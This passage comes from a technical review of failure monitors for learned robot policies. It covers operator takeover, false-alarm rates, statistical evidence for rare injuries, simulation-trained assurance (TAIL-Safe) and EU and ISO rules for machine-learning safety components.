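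This distinction affects which fallback to choose, because answering a question is much less work for the person than steering the arm. The system can still choose the wrong fallback if its world model predicts a successful grasp that the policy cannot achieve.

Other methods decide when a VLA should ask for help while it is moving. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty in the VLA's individual output tokens. It worked most reliably when trained on detailed labels of when help was necessary, and conformal prediction served mainly as a baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for help by testing complete rollouts. This accounts for how one uncertain action can affect everything that follows, but it limits only task failures, not injuries.

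A robot that asks for help more often generally succeeds more often, but it places a greater burden on the helper. *ENCP* (2026) reports a simulation in which an agent followed written directions through buildings. The agent succeeded in 71.2% of attempts without help, 76.9% with an ask rate of 6.4%, 91.1% with 32.3%, and 98.8% with 68.7%. The simulated helper knew the whole route and never made a mistake, so a real person would probably improve the results less.

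### Letting an operator take over

An operator can take over when the policy cannot do the task and a spoken answer would not be enough. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025), an operator watched a robot arm and pressed a trigger on a virtual reality controller whenever the policy seemed likely to fail. The operator's commands immediately replaced the policy's. Releasing the trigger returned control to the policy, and the system saved the correction, with the moments just before it, as a new training example.

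The researchers started with 20 full demonstrations of each task and added either more full demonstrations or the same number of takeovers. They ran ten trials with each retrained policy. Where the table gives two scores, the first is for a policy with a camera on the gripper and the second is for a policy with a camera facing the scene.

| Task | 20 more demonstrations | 20 takeovers | 40 more demonstrations | 40 takeovers |
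|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice moved in 45 seconds | 19.8 g | 35.4 g | 41.0 g | 49.2 g |
| Putting a pen in a box | 60%, 40% | 100%, 90% | 60%, 70% | 90%, 100% |
| Folding trousers | 57.5%, 45% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 82.5%, 80% |

Takeovers produced better policies even though the recordings were shorter. For the rice task, the larger set with takeovers totaled 466 seconds, compared with 869 seconds for the set of full demonstrations. Ten trials are too few to measure each gain precisely, but results consistently improved, apart from small dips such as the pen task's drop from 100% to 90% after more takeovers.

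These results are about training, not preventing injuries. The operator was already watching and decided when to intervene, and Moletta and colleagues did not measure the operator's reaction time. An operator who is supervising several robots or doing something else first has to notice the alarm, look at the right scene and work out what is wrong. Even if this took only three seconds, a person walking at 2 metres per second would cover 6 metres in that time. In Tempe, Uber's system alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which was far too late for taking over to help.

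Asking an operator for help is a good choice once the robot is in a safe state. The robot should reach that state first, rather than keep moving under a failing policy while it waits for someone to answer.

### False alarms and graded responses

If most alarms turn out to be false, people may start to ignore them or switch them off, which is known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a home robot does 50 jobs a day and would fail at one of them. At FIPER's average rates, it would raise about 17 false alarms a day and usually one correct one.

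Designers can also weaken a safety function because they expect false alarms, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking by a second. The experiments on asking for help measure how often a robot interrupts people, but not how people's attention changes after weeks of interruptions. Ren and colleagues assume a helper who always answers faithfully, and the helper in *ENCP* is a program that cannot get tired. How quickly a household would stop responding to its robot is still unknown, and it could considerably affect how useful a monitor is in practice.

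One solution is to make false alarms less disruptive. If each of the 17 false alarms stops the arm until someone arrives a minute later, the household loses 17 minutes of robot time a day and somebody has to walk over 17 times. If each alarm only slows the arm to half speed for ten seconds, the total delay is less than a minute and a half, and nobody has to do anything.

Designers can give each response its own threshold. With 50 successful calibration rollouts, setting the threshold at the 41st smallest peak score gives a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, which may be acceptable for slowing down. Setting it at the highest score reduces that limit to 2%, which may be acceptable for calling an operator. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures differ in severity, but notes that the exchangeability assumption is less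 plausible in tasks with many steps.

Slowing the arm to half speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter but doubles the time it spends near the person. A mild response may also be too weak for a serious fault, so a sudden rise in the monitor's score or any unexpected contact should trigger the stronger response at once. Graded responses don't help when the monitor misses a fault, because the robot responds only after an alarm.

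The robot also needs a rule for when to start again. In two of Moletta and colleagues' rice trials, the score for unfamiliar observations peaked near the end, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook its camera. An emergency stop could also raise the score this way, so the robot should let the camera settle before using the score to decide whether to resume. After contact with a person, even a low score is not enough reason to move, because the observations may look familiar while someone's hand is still under the robot's arm.

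## Testing a monitor and judging whether it is good enough

Researchers have mostly tested monitors on whether they predict failed tasks, with no people in the scene. Before a developer puts the kitchen arm beside someone, the tests also have to show how often the arm would still hurt a person with the monitor running, and how often the monitor would interrupt work that was going well.

### A test procedure

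1. List the hazards, such as an elbow in the face, a clamped hand or spilled tea. Define each one by something measurable, for instance contact above a set force, and record it separately from task success.
2. Choose shifts that played no part in building the monitor. If the developers trained it with moved cameras and new tablecloths, they could test it with glass cups, evening light and a person who reaches early.
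3. Split the data by whole rollout, so that no rollout supplies steps to both the training set and the test set.
4. Include unfamiliar conditions in which the policy succeeds and familiar ones in which it fails. Otherwise a monitor that only detects novelty will look like one that detects failure.
5. Add people. Where the arm might hit someone, use a dummy with force sensors instead.
6. Fix the threshold, then measure misses, false alarms per working hour and the warning time before contact.

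Mahato and Ren tested their probe on scenes that matched its training data, then set out a similar protocol for testing probes like it. The protocol requires new starting positions, separate tests for new random seeds, tasks and shifts, and a check that the recorded failure times are right. Developers must also adjust the strength of each shift on separate data until the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because they need failed runs to detect misses and successful runs to detect false alarms.

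Neighbouring steps of a rollout are nearly identical, so 100 rollouts of 400 steps provide 40,000 scores but only 100 independent examples. Mahato and Ren therefore recommend calculating the margin of error by resampling whole rollouts.

Counting only the alarms that come early enough for the robot to stop can change a monitor's test result considerably. Suppose an arm moves towards a dummy in 20 tests and the monitor raises an alarm before contact in 18 of them, or 90%. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds to brake and seven of those alarms come less than 0.4 seconds before contact, the monitor gave a useful warning in only 11 tests, or 55%. To measure the warning time, developers have to let the arm carry on after the alarm, which is one reason to use a dummy.

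### Why a good ranking is not enough

Many studies report the AUC (also called AUROC), which summarises how well a score separates failures from successes across all possible thresholds, but a running robot uses only one.

Two monitors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of failures at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose monitor A scores half of the failures above every success and scores the other half no better than at random. Monitor B spreads all the failures evenly among the top-scoring half of the successes. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a 1% false-alarm rate, A catches about half of the failures and B catches 2%.

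The AUC also stays the same when failures become rarer, even though a larger share of the alarms are then false. Mahato and Ren's probe had an AUC of 0.972 but still gave more than three warnings per undisturbed rollout. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how rare the dangerous steps are, was only 0.352.

### How many alarms are real

FIPER, which raises an alarm only when an observation is unusual and the robot's plans are scattered, caught 91% of failures on average and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. Suppose a kitchen arm whose monitor has the same rates makes 1,000 handovers and fails in 20 of them.

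- Of the 20 failures, the monitor catches 91%, or about 18.
- Of the 980 successes, it interrupts 35%, or 343.
- Only 18 of the 361 alarms are real, which is about 5%.

An alarm therefore raises the probability of failure from 2% to only 5%. Silence is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 0.3%.

Test sets usually contain many more failures than everyday use does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in a home. The same monitor gives these results per 1,000 handovers:

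| Handovers that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 364 | 210 | 63% |
| 10% | 91 | 315 | 22% |
| 2% | 18 | 343 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 350 | 0.3% |

If each handover takes two minutes, 343 false alarms in 1,000 handovers is about ten per working hour. To reduce that to one false alarm per eight-hour day, the monitor could interrupt only about one in 235 successful handovers. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction would take about 235 successful calibration rollouts.

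Injuries should be much rarer than failed handovers. If the arm would injure someone in one of every 10,000 handovers, this monitor would give roughly 3,800 false alarms for every injury it warned of. Even that estimate assumes the monitor catches 91% of injuries, a rate taken from tests of failed tasks.

### How much evidence a claim about rare harm needs

Suppose a robot injures people at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of no injuries in n independent hours is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is the 95% upper bound:

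e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 hours without an injury, the developers can therefore say only that the rate is probably below one injury in 333 hours. To show that it is below one in a million hours, the upper limit of performance level d, they need about three million hours without an injury. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or just over a year for 1,000 robots working eight hours a day. A single injury in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

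The hours must also resemble future use. Three million hours with adults in offices provide little evidence about how the robot will operate around toddlers in kitchens. If the developers retrain the policy, the old hours come from what is in effect a different robot, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

Developers can reduce the number of test hours by estimating separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the protection fails in it. Suppose ordinary use shows that someone leans into the arm's path once in 100 hours. The injury rate then stays below one in a million hours if the protection fails in fewer than one in 10,000 of these cases. By the same 3/n rule, 30,000 staged approaches without a failure would support that figure, and at one minute each they would take 500 hours. The calculation holds only if the staged approaches are as difficult as the real ones,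 and the estimate of once in 100 hours has its own margin of error.

### What simulation can replace

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained a monitor for a Franka arm on simulated successes and failures. They photographed the scene 100 times and used Gaussian splatting to turn the pictures into a three-dimensional digital copy in about 20 minutes. In the copy, they moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the policy's actions. This produced about 500 rollouts per task, about 40% of them failures.

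Their copy reproduces the look of the scene and the geometry of the arm, but does not simulate contact or friction. It can show a gripper heading past a cup, but not how hard the gripper would press on a hand. To estimate that force, developers need a simulator that models contact forces, and measurements on a dummy to check the model.

A simulator is also useful for varying the details of known situations, such as a person's position and angle to the arm. It is much less useful for showing what new people might do. Thumm and colleagues, for example, based their simulated cases on a single test subject. Simulated hours can count towards the three million only for hazards that the simulator contains and reproduces accurately. One way to check its accuracy is to run the same few hundred cases in simulation and on the real robot, then compare the outcomes and alarms.

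### Assurance before the robot starts

Ahmed and Begum also propose that a policy should not start a task without "task success assurance", a yes-or-no judgement that the robot will carry out the task as it learned it from the demonstrations. With such assurance, they write, a robot would never break a glass through a bad grasp. Refusing to start is one of the safer responses, because the kitchen arm has not yet lifted the tea.

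TAIL-Safe bases this judgement on three scores: whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks like those in the training data, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network weights the scores according to the stage of the task and subtracts a threshold. The result, h, is positive when the task still looks feasible. A second network estimates the lowest value that h will reach if the policy carries on:

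Q(now) = min(h(now), γ × Q(next step))

where γ is a discount factor. This resembles UNISafe's safety value, except that it follows the policy's own next action instead of the best available one. When Q nears zero, the monitor changes the planned action in the direction that raises Q the most.

Ahmed and Begum call the assurance empirical because it depends on what the networks learned from the simulated rollouts. It holds only while objects stay within the simulation's range of 5 cm and 30 degrees and remain visible under the lighting. Ahmed and Begum tested it on two real tasks. Even 500 test rollouts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%.

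None of the three scores accounts for people, so the arm could report full assurance that it will deliver the cup even when someone's hand is in its path. A developer could add a score for danger to people, but would need examples of people in danger to train it.

### What rules and standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies to robots and other machines from 20 January 2027. It names safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The law allows these components, but according to the European Parliament's summary, an independent body, not just the manufacturer, must assess them before they go on sale.

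The Regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving", as the trade blog Cristal Standards (2025) points out, so it is not entirely clear which monitors need this assessment. A monitor that keeps learning in the customer's kitchen seems clearly covered. It is less certain whether the term covers a network that stopped learning at the factory, and most monitors in published experiments are of this kind.

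The Regulation also requires the control systems of autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct it at any time. Manufacturers of these machines must enable the recording of data on the safety system's decisions and keep the data for a year, which would help investigators find out why a monitor missed something. For machines in general, no part or load may fall, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

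In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that, until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

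In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of the reason. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this objection, because its rules on assessment and recording apply from January 2027 to the systems they cover. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French analysis of the changes, notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet. Manufacturers and assessors therefore have to meet the general requirements without an agreed method for testing a learned monitor.

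International standards offer even less for home robots. The current edition of ISO 10218-1, the main safety standard for industrial robots, does not apply to consumer products or to places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. According to ISO's original proposal, no existing standard covered such robots in industry. As of June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft, and it too is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots it refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. A parallel European project began in January 2026 (DIN, *prEN ISO 25785-1*).

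ISO and IEC have also published a technical report on AI in safety functions generally, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished as *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* (2024). The report gives non-binding guidance on both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard a machine controlled by AI. It warns that a model which is neither transparent nor complete is hard to reconcile with functional safety requirements, and that continued learning undermines earlier tests because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers verified.

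A planned specification, TS 22440, would turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, the specification's first part will cover the same two arrangements and work alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which gives examples, was still a draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026. For now, a learned monitor can become an approved safety function under EU law, but none of these documents accepts such monitors as a class or includes a finished test for them.

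### Should a learned monitor count as protection?

Some argue that a learned monitor should only add to conventional certified protection, such as force limits, safe stops and a safety shield. Their main argument is that low failure rates are hard to prove. If the certified protection alone keeps injuries below one in a million hours, the robot meets its target even if the monitor misses every failure. The developers then need to show only that the monitor helps and that its alarms do no harm, which takes hundreds of tests instead of millions of hours.

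This argument fails if designers relax the certified protection because a monitor is present. Uber's test car in Tempe is a warning, because its automated driving system disabled Volvo's separate automatic braking.

The opposing position is that conventional protection cannot cover a robot that does open-ended work in a home. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports the view of Erikk Cass of iMerit, which supplies AI data services. Cass describes homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects, and argues that robots must keep learning from unexpected situations. Koetsier adds that when a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. Cass's company could profit from such learning, and the article gives no injury data, but the argument does not depend on either.

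Limits on speed and force also cannot prevent harm that involves no collision, such as when a robot hands a toddler a knife or brings someone another person's medicine. To prevent this, the robot has to recognise objects, people and what they are doing, which usually requires machine learning in an ordinary home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology, so certification may not soon settle whether a monitor is good enough.

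The two positions are strongest for different hazards. Conventional protection can limit a moving arm's speed and force without understanding the scene, so there is little reason to let a learned monitor replace it. For the knife and the medicine, there may be no conventional protection, and a learned monitor with an uncertain miss rate can still be better than no monitor, but that does not mean the robot should do the job. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where they can before they turn to protective devices, so keeping knives out of the robot's reach comes before training a monitor to notice them.

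A robot that accepts any spoken request also cannot easily meet the requirement of a defined task. A manufacturer could list the permitted jobs, such as carrying lidded cups and folding laundry, and test the policy and its monitor on each. The robot would then be much easier to assess, but it would no longer do open-ended work.
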